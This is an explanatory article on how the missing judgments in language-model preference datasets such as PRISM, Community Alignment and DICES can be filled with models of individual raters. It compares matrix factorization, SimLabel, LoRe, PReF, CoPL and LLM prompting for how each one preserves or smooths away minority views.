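# Filling Gaps in Preference Data with Models of Individual Raters

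## Why most preference judgments are missing, and what it means to preserve a minority view

Preference data records which of a language model's responses to a prompt people prefer. Developers collect these judgments from people called raters and train the model to produce more of what they favoured. Each rater sees only a small fraction of the responses, so nearly all the possible judgments, one for every rater on every response, are missing. Some researchers fill these gaps with models of individual raters, which predict what a particular person would have said about a response they never saw. The main worry is that the predictions drift toward the most common type of rater, so that the filled dataset looks more complete but contains less disagreement than there is among the raters.

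### How a judgment becomes a reward

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One response affirms the user's faith, and another offers secular comfort. A rater can pick one or score each on a scale. Scores are noisier, but they hold more information because they can be converted into a ranking and can't be recovered from one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose a scale for the extra information, but they concede that scoring takes more mental effort than choosing and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. The number of comparisons a judgment yields also depends on the format. Four scored responses give six ordered pairs if there are no ties. Picking the best of four gives only three, because the order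 of the other three responses remains unknown, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) point out in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*.

Developers usually train a reward model on these pairs. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, an estimate of how good the response is. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, links two such numbers to the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

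$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose ten people judge the two responses about loss, and seven prefer the secular one while three prefer the one that affirms faith. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing the secular response. The same difference would fit ten people who were all undecided and each chose the secular response 70% of the time. To distinguish a divided population from an undecided one, a modeller has to give each rater $i$ a separate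 reward $r_i(x, y)$, which requires data on who made each judgment.

### The matrix and its gaps

Preference data fits naturally into a rater-by-item matrix, which has one row per rater and one column per item. An item is anything that raters judge, such as a pair of responses to one prompt. In the example below, capital letters are human judgments, lower-case letters are model predictions, and dots are empty cells.

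| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | · | B | · | · | · |
| Rater 2 | A | · | *b* | · | A | · |
| Rater 3 | · | B | · | · | A | · |
| Rater 4 | · | · | · | B | · | A |
| Simulated rater | *a* | *b* | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* |

Human judgments fill 8 of the 24 cells in the four human rows. This share, one third, is called the density of the matrix.

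The *b* in Rater 2's row is an imputation, a prediction of what a real person would have said. Raters 1 and 2 agreed on item 1, and Rater 1 chose B on item 3, so a model might guess that Rater 2 would choose B there too. The bottom row is an augmentation, which comes from a simulated rater, a model set up to judge as an invented person would.

The two operations differ in how a researcher can check them. Rater 2 is a real person, so the researcher can ask them about item 3, or hide a judgment they did make and see whether the model recovers it. A simulated rater doesn't correspond to any real person, so the researcher can only check whether a group of simulated raters resembles a group of people. Neither operation raises the density, which counts only human judgments.

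### How empty real datasets are

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform in late 2023. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values and held about six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they live. In each conversation, the rater wrote the opening prompt, read responses from up to four of 21 models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater did not see. The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two responses at each further turn. This produced 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored responses.

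Because raters wrote their own prompts, nearly every column has exactly one entry. Verhoeven and colleagues count 1,396 raters in the conversation data, so about one cell in 1,400 is filled, a density of 0.07%. Counting everyone who took the survey makes it one in 1,500. The density is the same whether a column stands for a turn or a single response. Doubling the number of raters would halve the density, because with one rater per item it equals one divided by the number of raters.

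The pattern of the gaps is a bigger obstacle than their number. Almost no two raters in PRISM judged the same responses, so the matrix alone provides next to no evidence on whether any two of them agree. A model has to get that evidence by treating similar prompts and responses as the same item or by using the survey. In a few cases, people happened to ask the same thing. One cluster of prompts amounting to "Does God exist?" has seven religious and seven irreligious raters. Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted in such clusters even with the topic fixed.

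The gaps are not random either. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and people in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. So a model that predicts how a rater from another region would score a response about abortion relies on data from the few people there who chose to bring it up, and they may not be typical.

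The matrix's density also depends on what the analyst treats as a column. If each of PRISM's 21 models is one column, the average rater has scored 14 of them and the matrix is two thirds full. The gaps are then close to random, because the software assigned the models. But each cell now averages over whatever that rater happened to ask, so a view about one topic can't be separated from a general liking for one model.

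Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment partly to supply the overlap that PRISM lacks. It contains 233,319 judgments by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose one response out of four each time. The median rater made 67 judgments, compared with 19 in PRISM. Some conversations opened with a prompt that the researchers had prepared, and for 2,582 prompts, at least ten raters judged the same set of responses. The researchers started with 1,146 English prompts and had them translated, so the 2,582 presumably include some prompts in more than one language, and most of the overlap is between raters in the same country.

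Still, Community Alignment is no denser overall than PRISM. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and only the first turn could use a prepared prompt. At least half of the judgments therefore fall on prompts that one rater wrote alone, so the average item was judged by at most two of the 3,603 raters, a density of at most one in 1,800. If exactly ten people judged each of the 2,582 shared prompts and nobody shared anything else, the density would be about one in 3,200. The true density lies between the two. The shared prompts do provide a block of columns in which a modeller can see how people disagree about the same text.

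Community Alignment also addresses a different gap. Raters can't show that they prefer a faith-affirming response if none of the responses they are offered affirms faith. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models and found that 60 to 80% of the sets had no response that leaned toward traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. They then asked a model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded response rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment. Predicting the missing ratings in older datasets doesn't close this gap, because the responses themselves are missing.

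DICES is at the other extreme. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people judge the safety of conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. In one part, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, which makes 43,050 rows and a density of 100%. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, but the matrix for the remaining 104 is still full. In a second part, 173 raters each judged a subset of 990 conversations, and the resulting 72,104 rows fill 42% of the possible cells. DICES is the obvious place to hide judgments and test whether a model recovers them. However, its raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias and misinformation, so their answers measure safety rather than preference.

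Two more datasets fall in between. *Marformer* (2026), a method for predicting missing human ratings, uses a dataset in which a language model rated every conversation and up to three of 24 human judges rated each one. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, showing each a random 20 of 60 prompts.

| Dataset | Human raters | One column is | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
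| Community Alignment | 3,603 | a turn with four responses | 0.03% to 0.06% |
| PRISM | 1,396 | a turn or a scored response | 0.07% |
| Conversations in *Marformer* | 24 | a conversation, on one criterion | about 12.5% |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | a prompt with four responses | 33% |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 173 | a conversation | 42% |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123 | a conversation | 100% |

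The dense matrices come from fixing a short list of items in advance, while the sparse ones come from letting people talk about what they cared about. More careful data collection would not remove this trade-off.

### Why the data must show who judged what

Many preference datasets don't record which rater made each judgment. The widely used Helpful and Harmless data from the AI company Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, with one judgment per prompt and, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets, no breakdown by rater. Without rater identifiers, the judgments can't be arranged in a matrix with a row for each person. Imputation therefore can't fill in a person's missing judgments, and a simulated rater can't be based on a real person's pattern of judgments. Nobody can tell whether the dissenting votes came from a few people who dissent on everything or from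 many who each dissented once.

The identifier also has to stay the same from one conversation to the next. *PEBS* (2026), which calibrates a reward model for each rater, uses PRISM as its main test for this reason. It estimates two numbers for each person, which requires linking that person's scores across conversations. Demographic labels are a weaker substitute because people of the same age or religion disagree with each other, and a rater type, a group with similar patterns of judgment, may share no demographic trait.

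Repeated judgments by the same person also help distinguish a minority view from a slip. A minority view is a judgment that most raters of an item do not share but a smaller rater type holds consistently, so a single dissenting score may not qualify. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for raters who contradicted themselves and found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same model's identical response to the same prompt two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. Because the search kept only pairs that differed, these cases do not show how often raters contradict themselves, but they do show that a single odd score can be a slip. Removing seemingly careless raters can also remove sincere judgments. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, a sensible rule that would also exclude someone who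 sincerely found all 350 conversations safe.

Treating dissent as noise by default would be a mistake too. In 30% of the 350 DICES conversations, an expert labeled the conversation "unsafe" while the crowd's majority label was "safe". Any rater who said "unsafe" in those cases was in the minority but agreed with the expert.

### Why anyone fills the gaps

The most obvious reason most judgments are missing is cost. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £16,000 for 1,500 people. To complete the PRISM matrix, every rater would have to judge about 27,000 turns written by others. If each judgment took one minute, which is a guess, that would come to about 450 hours per person and £5.7 million in pay. Kirk and colleagues note that the expense and inconvenience of research with people make simulated responses more attractive.

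Another reason to fill gaps is to balance the data across groups. Zhang and colleagues tried to match the population of chatbot users in each country, but people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and the Indian sample came out 69% male. Even after a second round of recruitment, they could balance the data on age, gender and ethnicity only by setting aside 39% of the raters they had paid, which left 2,215 of 3,603. Augmentation is meant to add the missing rows instead. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows why the makeup of the sample matters. They let random panels of PRISM raters choose a favourite model, then measured how well the choice suited everyone else. In the US sample, panels of 100 white raters appeared to do better for the population on average than representative panels of 100, but left non-white people worse off.

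Developers may also want estimates for people who have judged very few items, such as a new user with three judgments on record, or for items that did not exist when the raters were available. PRISM's 21 models date from 2023, so its raters never judged responses from newer models. Developers can get those judgments only by finding the raters again or by predicting what they would say.

### Three things a filled matrix can keep or lose

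Whether a filled matrix preserves a minority view depends on what one wants to preserve. Suppose the ten raters from before also compare two responses to a second prompt, about choosing a career. Response A emphasizes self-fulfilment, and response B emphasizes a secure income. The three raters who preferred the faith-affirming response to the first prompt (also labeled B) prefer B here too. Now suppose all their judgments are missing and a model has to supply them.

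| How the cells get filled | Share choosing B on each prompt | Of the 3 real B raters, how many get B | Raters with B on both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true judgments | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Write A everywhere | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Draw B with a 30% chance, cell by cell | 30% on average | about 1 | about 1 |
| Give the three B rows to three other raters | 30% | 0 | 3 |

The first thing to preserve is the share of raters who hold the minority view. Filling every cell with A erases that share even though 70% of the cells are correct, so average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens to minorities.

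Preserving a minority view also means preserving which raters hold it. Filling in missing judgments at random keeps the share of dissenters the same on average, but it assigns the minority view to raters who don't hold it. On any one prompt, two of the three real dissenters are typically given a judgment they don't hold.

The third property is which views go together across items. Random draws lose this too. On average, they give only about one rater in ten B on both prompts, when it should be three in ten, and they give about four in ten a mixed pair of views that no real person in the example held. The last line of the table preserves the third property without the second, since the bloc of raters who prefer B on both prompts is intact but contains the wrong people.

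When the filled-in matrix is exactly right for every rater, it also has the right combinations of views, and exactly right combinations give the right share for each view. The reverse is not true, so a method can keep the share of a minority view perfectly and still lose both who holds it and what else they think.

How much this matters depends on the use. Random draws are good enough for someone who needs only the distribution of opinion on one item, called a soft label (70% for A, 30% for B). Personalising a model to its users requires knowing which rater holds which view. Finding blocs of opinion, or checking whether a group that is often in the minority is treated fairly, requires the combinations of views. In augmentation, a simulated rater replaces nobody, so matching views to raters has no clear meaning and only the shares and the combinations can be checked.

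The gap between the first property and the second has already appeared in practice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate 530 re-recruited PRISM raters. The simulated raters recovered people's overall ranking of the competing models, which is a coarser version of getting the shares right, but they did far worse on individual judgments than the raters' own consistency would allow.

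## How models predict what a rater would have said

The crudest way to fill in a missing judgment is to use the average of other raters' judgments on the same item, as the deliberation platform Polis does. Every rater with a missing judgment for that item then gets the same prediction. Better methods use the rater's other judgments, how often they agree with other people, or a description of who they are. Each method also has a fallback, which is the prediction it makes when it has almost no information about the rater. The fallback matters most for people with rare views, because few others in the data resemble them.

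### Matrix factorization

Recommender systems had this problem before language models did, since each viewer rates only a few of the films in a catalogue. A common solution is matrix factorization, which predicts the score that rater $u$ would give item $j$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{s}_{uj} = \mu + b_u + b_j + p_u^\top q_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores in the matrix. The offsets $b_u$ and $b_j$ are how far the rater's scores and the item's scores tend to fall above or below that average. The last term multiplies two short vectors, one for the rater and one for the item, position by position and adds up the results. Each position stands for a pattern of disagreement. The fitting procedure finds the patterns that best explain the scores, so nobody has to choose them in advance. A researcher who inspects them afterwards may notice that one separates religious responses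 from secular ones. The model is called low-rank because it describes every rater with a few shared patterns.

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 100 and the average is 60. A strict rater has an offset of −5, and a well-liked response that affirms the user's faith has an offset of +8. The rater's vector is (3, −1) and the response's is (4, 2), so their dot product is 3 × 4 + (−1) × 2 = 10. The prediction is 60 − 5 + 8 + 10 = 73. For another rater who is equally strict but has the vector (−3, −1), the dot product is −14 and the prediction is 49, so the 24-point difference comes entirely from the raters' vectors.

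To find these numbers, the modeller minimizes the squared error on the cells that hold real judgments, plus a penalty on large values:

$$\sum_{(u,j)\ \text{observed}} (s_{uj} - \hat{s}_{uj})^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_u \big(b_u^2 + \lVert p_u \rVert^2\big) + \sum_j \big(b_j^2 + \lVert q_j \rVert^2\big) \right)$$

Without the penalty, a rater with two judgments could get an extreme vector that fits both perfectly and predicts the rater's other judgments badly. The penalty pulls every offset and vector toward zero, and a rater whose offset and vector are both zero gets the prediction $\mu + b_j$, which is roughly the item's average. When a rater has few judgments, matrix factorization therefore falls back toward predicting the item's average, the crude method it was meant to improve on.

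The prediction for a rater moves further from the fallback as they judge more. If everything else is fixed and a rater's $n$ scores lie $d$ points from the prediction on average, the best offset is $nd/(n + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 5$, a rater who consistently scores 20 points below everyone else gets an offset of −5.7 after two judgments, −15.8 after 19 (the median in PRISM), and −18.6 after 67 (the median in Community Alignment).

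The number of judgments isn't enough, though. With a single pattern, the best value for the rater's vector is

$$p_u = \frac{\sum_j q_j d_j}{\lambda + \sum_j q_j^2}$$

where $d_j$ is the part of the rater's score on item $j$ that the averages and offsets don't explain. Items with $q_j = 0$ add nothing to either sum. If the pattern is about religion and a devout rater has judged 60 responses about recipes and travel, $p_u$ is still zero, and the model predicts an ordinary reaction to a response that affirms faith.

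A rater with an unusual combination of views can also get $p_u = 0$. In the earlier example of ten raters, three preferred both the faith-affirming response and the secure income, and seven preferred neither, so a single pattern with $q_j = 1$ on both items fits all ten. Suppose an eleventh rater likes the faith-affirming response but puts self-fulfilment ahead of income. The two judgments count as −1 and +1, so the sum in the numerator is zero, and so is $p_u$. The model treats this rater, who has clear opinions on both questions, the same as someone who has judged nothing. A second pattern would fix this, but the fitting procedure is unlikely to devote one to a single person.

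Matrix factorization also needs several judgments in each column. PRISM has only one per column, so almost any arrangement of rater vectors fits the data.

### Borrowing from similar raters

Another approach fills a rater's empty cell by copying from the raters who most resemble them. *SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this for people who label the emotion shown in video clips. Its purpose-built dataset has ten raters, 2,311 clips, eight possible labels and a density of 21%. These are labels rather than preferences, but the procedure would work the same way for a choice between two responses.

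SimLabel trains a separate model for each rater. The model takes a clip and outputs a probability for every label. Clips that the rater labeled are ordinary training examples. Most earlier methods skip clips the rater didn't label, but SimLabel gives them substitute labels based on the predictions of the other raters' models.

It first measures how similar each pair of raters is, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

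$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The share of items on which two raters agree is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)$. If two raters both choose A 70% of the time and B otherwise, they would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. If they agree on 75% of the items they share, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.40. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

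The substitute for rater $u$'s missing label is a mix of predictions:

$$\bar{p}_u = \sum_{v \neq u} w_{v,u}\, \hat{p}_v$$

The sum runs over the raters $v$ who did label the clip, $\hat{p}_v$ is the prediction of rater $v$'s model for that clip, and the weight $w_{v,u}$ comes from the kappa between $u$ and $v$. The result is a soft label that serves as a training target for $u$'s model.

SimLabel then decides whether to write a definite label into the cell. It computes a confidence score from the largest probability in the mix and from the entropy $H$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

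$$c = \max(\bar{p}_u) \times \left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p}_u)}{H_{\max}}\right)$$

$H_{\max}$ is the entropy when all labels are equally likely. If $c$ reaches a threshold, the most probable label goes into the cell. The threshold that worked best for Zhang, Lian and colleagues was 0.6. With two possible labels, it works out like this:

| Mix of the other raters' predictions | $H / H_{\max}$ | Confidence $c$ | At a threshold of 0.6 |
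|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.08 | stays empty |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | stays empty |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.68 | gets the majority label |

When there are two possible labels, SimLabel fills a cell only if one of them has a probability of at least about 93%. With eight labels, as in the video data, 80% can be enough if the remaining probability all falls on one other label. In both cases, SimLabel first fills the cells on which similar raters agree and leaves the contested ones for later. An earlier version of *SimLabel* (2025) reports that the best threshold fell slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.6, when the researchers removed 40% of the labels.

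Most-likely filling always uses the most probable label, while random-draw filling draws a label according to the probabilities. As in the earlier example, most-likely filling erases the minority label, which here should appear in one in twenty cells if the 95% in the last row is accurate.

Finally, SimLabel recalculates kappa with the new labels included, and the cycle repeats. Zhang, Lian and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle because better similarities should produce better labels, which should in turn produce better similarities. In their own tests, it improved average accuracy. But the new labels also count as evidence that raters agree. Suppose two raters share 20 items and agree on 12, with both labels equally common, so kappa is 0.2. SimLabel then fills 30 more of the first rater's cells with labels that match the second rater's. They now agree on 42 of 50 items and kappa is 0.68,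 though neither rater has judged anything new. The published algorithm never removes a label once it is in the matrix, though the supplement discusses ways to stop errors from spreading.

How SimLabel treats a rater who resembles nobody depends on whether the weights add up to one, which neither version of the paper specifies. They presumably do, since the formulas treat the mix as a set of probabilities. If the raw kappas were the weights, nine other raters with a kappa of 0.5 each would produce "probabilities" that add up to 4.5. Suppose a rater's kappa with each of three others is 0.02. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are a third each, so the rater gets the plain average of the other three. If that average is 95% for A, $c$ is 0.68 and SimLabel fills the cell with A, just as it would if every kappa were 0.8. The confidence score measures how much the other raters agree with one another,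 not how much they agree with the rater whose cell is being filled. Without the scaling, the mix would be 0.057 and 0.003, $c$ would be about 0.04, and the cell would stay empty, which seems like the better outcome for an outlier.

SimLabel can also give a dissenter the majority label when other raters share the dissenter's view. It uses one kappa per pair of raters for all topics, so someone who dissents only on religion has a high kappa with nearly everyone. Suppose that in the group of ten, each of the three dissenters agrees with the majority on 90 of 100 items and disagrees on ten religious ones. If both labels are equally common, a dissenter's kappa is 0.8 with each of the seven majority raters and 1 with each of the other two dissenters. If one dissenter's judgment on a religious item is missing and everyone else's model is certain, the majority view gets 5.6 / 7.6 of the weight, or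 74%, which is too low for SimLabel to fill in a label. In a group of twenty with only two dissenters, the majority view gets 14.4 / 15.4, about 93.5%. Now $c$ is 0.61, and SimLabel fills in the majority label even though the other dissenter agreed with the missing rater on every item.

The threshold only partly protects the first of these dissenters, because soft labels train their model even when they fall below the threshold. In the video dataset, one rater labeled 201 of the 2,311 clips. Soft labels can cover as many as 2,110 others, ten times the number of real labels, and the loss function in the earlier version weights both kinds equally. The model of a rater who labeled few clips therefore learns mostly from other people's labels.

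Short records also make kappa unreliable. If the gaps fall at random, the fraction of items that both raters in a pair have rated equals the density squared. At a density of 21%, a pair shares about 100 clips in the video data, which is enough for a rough estimate. At PRISM's density, there would be about one shared turn for every 70 pairs.

### Reward models with shared components

To compare raters who share no items, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace each column of the matrix with a description that a computer can derive from the text. A pretrained reward model turns every prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in which similar texts get similar values. For a comparison between two responses, let $\Delta$ be the embedding of response A minus the embedding of response B. LoRe predicts that rater $u$ will prefer A with probability

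$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\Delta^\top V w_u\big)$$

All raters share the matrix $V$, which has 4,096 rows and $K$ columns. Each column acts as a small reward model, called a component. The vector $w_u$ contains the rater's $K$ weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one. The prediction still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the reward is now a weighted average of the components' rewards.

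Suppose there are two components and $\Delta^\top V$ is (2, −1), so the first component favours the faith-affirming response by 2 and the second favours the secular one by 1. A rater with weights (0.3, 0.7) has a reward difference of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and a 48% chance of choosing the faith-affirming response. That chance is 88% for a rater with all their weight on the first component and 27% for one with all their weight on the second.

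Sharing $V$ means that each rater needs to supply much less data, which matters because the PRISM raters have only about four training comparisons each. Bose and colleagues train on 643 of these raters. Separate reward models of this kind would have 2.6 million parameters in total, while a model with five shared components has about 24,000, only five of them specific to each rater. LoRe learns $V$ and all the weights together. It averages the error within each rater before adding up across raters, so people who judged many comparisons don't dominate. But a type of rater that makes up 3% of the group still has only a 3% share in shaping $V$.

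For a new rater, LoRe keeps $V$ fixed and fits only the weights. Since these add up to one, a rater's predicted reward difference can't lie outside the range of the components. In the example, this range runs from −1 to 2, so the model gives even someone who would never choose the faith-affirming response at least a 27% chance of choosing it. If every component favours the same response, the model predicts that every rater will too, so it can predict a minority view only if $V$ already contains it.

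LoRe treats short records very differently than matrix factorization does. Its formula for fitting a new rater has no penalty that pulls the weights toward a typical rater. If a rater's only comparison is the one above and they chose the faith-affirming response, the best-fitting weights are (1, 0). Unless the optimizer stops early, LoRe therefore classifies the rater as an extreme case after one judgment. With no comparisons, all weights fit equally well and the prediction depends on where the optimizer starts. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the scarcity of data behind each rater's weights as a weakness of existing methods of this kind.

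#### Starting from the whole matrix

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, which uses almost the same formula as LoRe. PReF gives each rater a weight for each of several shared reward functions, but the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one. A rater who dislikes what one function rewards can get a negative weight for it, which LoRe doesn't allow.

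The difficulty is in the training. The model has to learn the components and the weights at the same time, and only their product affects the predictions. Doubling every weight and halving every component changes nothing, for instance, and there are many mediocre solutions in which training can get stuck. PReF therefore starts from a rough answer and improves it:

1. Arrange the judgments in a matrix $M$ with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses.
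2. Compute a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix. This splits it into patterns, each consisting of one number per rater, one number per pair and a strength. Keep the strongest few, so that $M \approx G S H^\top$, where $G$ holds the raters' numbers, $H$ the pairs' numbers and $S$ the strengths.
3. Use $G S^{1/2}$ as the first guess for the raters' weights and $S^{1/2} H^\top$ as the first guess for the components' values on each pair.
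4. Train a neural network to reproduce those values from the text, so that it can also score responses that no rater has seen.
5. Adjust the network and the weights together until they make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

In the example of the ten raters, we can record each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Seven rows of the matrix are then (1, 1) and three are (−1, −1). We can reproduce the whole matrix by multiplying a single pattern, (1, 1), by 1 for each of the seven raters and by −1 for each of the other three.

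An ordinary SVD requires a number in every cell, so Shenfeld and colleagues allow an approximation for sparse data. Any assumptions this involves about the gaps affect only the starting point, because step 5 uses only the cells with real data. The starting point can still matter, since results varied much more from one training run to the next when the researchers replaced the SVD with random numbers.

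The researcher also has to decide how many patterns to keep. On their version of PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain from keeping more than six, and the strengths of the patterns levelled off at roughly the same point. A pattern that only a few raters share tends to be weak, so it is likely to be dropped.

PReF is unusual in that its predictions lean toward indifference when it has little data on a rater. The penalty pulls the rater's weights toward zero, and if all the weights are zero, both responses get a reward of zero. The predicted probability is then 50%, even for a pair on which nearly everyone prefers A. Matrix factorization leans toward the average rater instead. A matrix filled by PReF would therefore overstate disagreement among raters, while one filled by matrix factorization would understate it.

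PReF can also select which pairs to show a new rater. It picks the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict from the rater's earlier choices, and 10 to 20 such comparisons are usually enough to estimate the weights. This would help the devout rater who has only judged recipes, since a comparison about religion would probably come up early. It can't help someone whose view doesn't correspond to any of the components, because the answers are only used to estimate the weights on those components.

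PReF needs several raters per pair, which PRISM doesn't provide. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-4o judge pairs in place of PRISM's raters, with 50 simulated judgments for each pair. This produced about 110,000 judgments and filled about 3% of the matrix. Each row represents a real person, but GPT-4o made the judgments, so the patterns PReF finds are in how GPT-4o interprets people's profiles.

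#### Passing information between raters

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses chains of shared judgments to compare raters. In the earlier matrix, Raters 1 and 3 rated no items in common. But Raters 1 and 2 both chose A on item 1, and Raters 2 and 3 both chose A on item 5. This is some evidence that Raters 1 and 3 are alike, and a method that compares raters two at a time misses it.

CoPL represents the data as a network whose nodes are the raters and responses. A link joins each rater to each response they judged and records whether they preferred or rejected it. Each node has a vector, initially random. In each round, CoPL updates a rater's vector using the vectors of the responses they judged, with one set of learned transformations for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. It updates the responses' vectors from the raters' vectors in the same way. After two rounds,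 Rater 1's vector contains information from Rater 2, and after four, it also contains information from Rater 3. The product of a rater's vector and a response's vector gives a score, and training adjusts the initial vectors and the transformations until these scores match the observed choices.

The strength of each link is $1/\sqrt{n_u n_r}$, where $n_u$ is the number of responses the rater preferred and $n_r$ is the number of raters who preferred the response. For the same rater, a link to a response that 400 people preferred is half as strong as a link to one that 100 people preferred. This makes sense because liking a popular response is weak evidence of a person's particular tastes.

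Rater 4 in the small matrix shares no item with anyone, so their vector reflects only their own two judgments. CoPL works on sparse data only if the judgments overlap. Choi and colleagues test it on 10,000 simulated raters who each judge as few as eight pairs from a shared pool of 25,993. The density is 0.03%, lower than in PRISM, but the average pair has three raters instead of one, which is enough to connect almost everybody.

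The network only covers responses that were in the data, so CoPL then trains a language model to score new ones. The language model has one small add-on module that all raters share and eight others that each change its scores in a different way. A rater's vector determines which of the eight is used, so raters with similar vectors get the same one. Because there are only eight, a rare type of rater may have to share a module with a larger group.

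When a new rater arrives, CoPL doesn't retrain anything. It finds the existing raters who preferred at least one of the same responses and averages their vectors. The weight of each neighbour $v$ depends on $\gamma_v$, the log-probability that $v$'s predicted preferences assign to the new rater's actual choices:

$$w_v = \frac{e^{\gamma_v/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\gamma_{v'}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Here the weights definitely add up to one, with the same consequence as in SimLabel. If a new rater has made eight choices and has two neighbours with $\gamma$ equal to −1 and −3, and $\tau$ is 1, the weights are 88% and 12%. The first neighbour is a good match, since the model of that person gives each of the eight choices a probability of about 88% on average. If the values are instead −21 and −23, the model of the better neighbour gives each choice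 a probability of only about 7% on average, so that neighbour and the new rater have almost opposite tastes. The weights are still 88% and 12%, because they depend only on the difference between the values. The new rater therefore gets mostly the tastes of the least bad match, or the plain average of all the neighbours if they match equally badly.

### Asking a language model

The last method uses a language model without any fitting. A researcher gives the model some of the rater's known judgments, each with the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, then adds a new pair and asks which response this person would prefer. A typical rater's whole record fits easily into a prompt. The answer can be a single choice, which amounts to most-likely filling, or a probability if the researcher can access the model's probabilities for each answer.

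The prompt can also contain a description of the rater, alone or alongside the judgments. Shenfeld and colleagues used descriptions alone when they filled in PRISM. They asked GPT-4o to pick the response that would suit the person, ignoring which was better in general. Because language models often favour whichever response comes first, they asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the answers. If the two answers conflict, the cell gets a value of one half, which looks like indifference but may only mean that the model was sensitive to the order.

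One profile in the paper describes a woman aged 18 to 24 who was born in Hong Kong and lives in Canada. She values kindness and honesty, wants straightforward feedback and has no religious affiliation. Her preference for straightforward feedback helps predict whether she would like a blunt response. For the response about loss that affirms the user's faith, the only direct clue is her lack of a religion, so GPT-4o has to rely on whatever it associates with young, unaffiliated women from Hong Kong. Some of them would find the response comforting, but her profile doesn't show whether she would.

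Prompting doesn't use the other rows of the matrix unless the researcher puts them into the prompt. For a rater with no history, the prediction therefore depends on what the language model learned in training about people's preferences, which may not match the majority in the dataset. Unlike the other methods, prompting doesn't require anyone else in the data to share the views of a rater with an unusual history, because the model was trained on text about many kinds of people who never rated anything. But the model has to give the few judgments in the prompt more weight than what it already associates with someone of that description.

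## What statistical theory says about smoothing

Many of the methods above fall back on an average when they have little information about a rater, so their predictions drift toward the average or most common rater, which is called smoothing. Some smoothing would occur even with a perfect model. The rest depends on which values the modeller puts in the empty cells, how many patterns the model keeps, and why the cells are empty.

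### Why averages shrink disagreement

Let $Y$ be 1 if a rater chooses response 2 and 0 if they choose response 1, and let $X$ be all the information the model has about the rater. The law of total variance splits the disagreement among raters into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first part is how much the average judgment differs between raters with different $X$. The second is how much raters with the same $X$ still disagree. If a modeller fills each cell with the predicted average $E[Y \mid X]$, all raters with the same $X$ get the same number and the second part disappears. The filled cells therefore vary less than the true judgments would, unless $X$ determines every judgment exactly.

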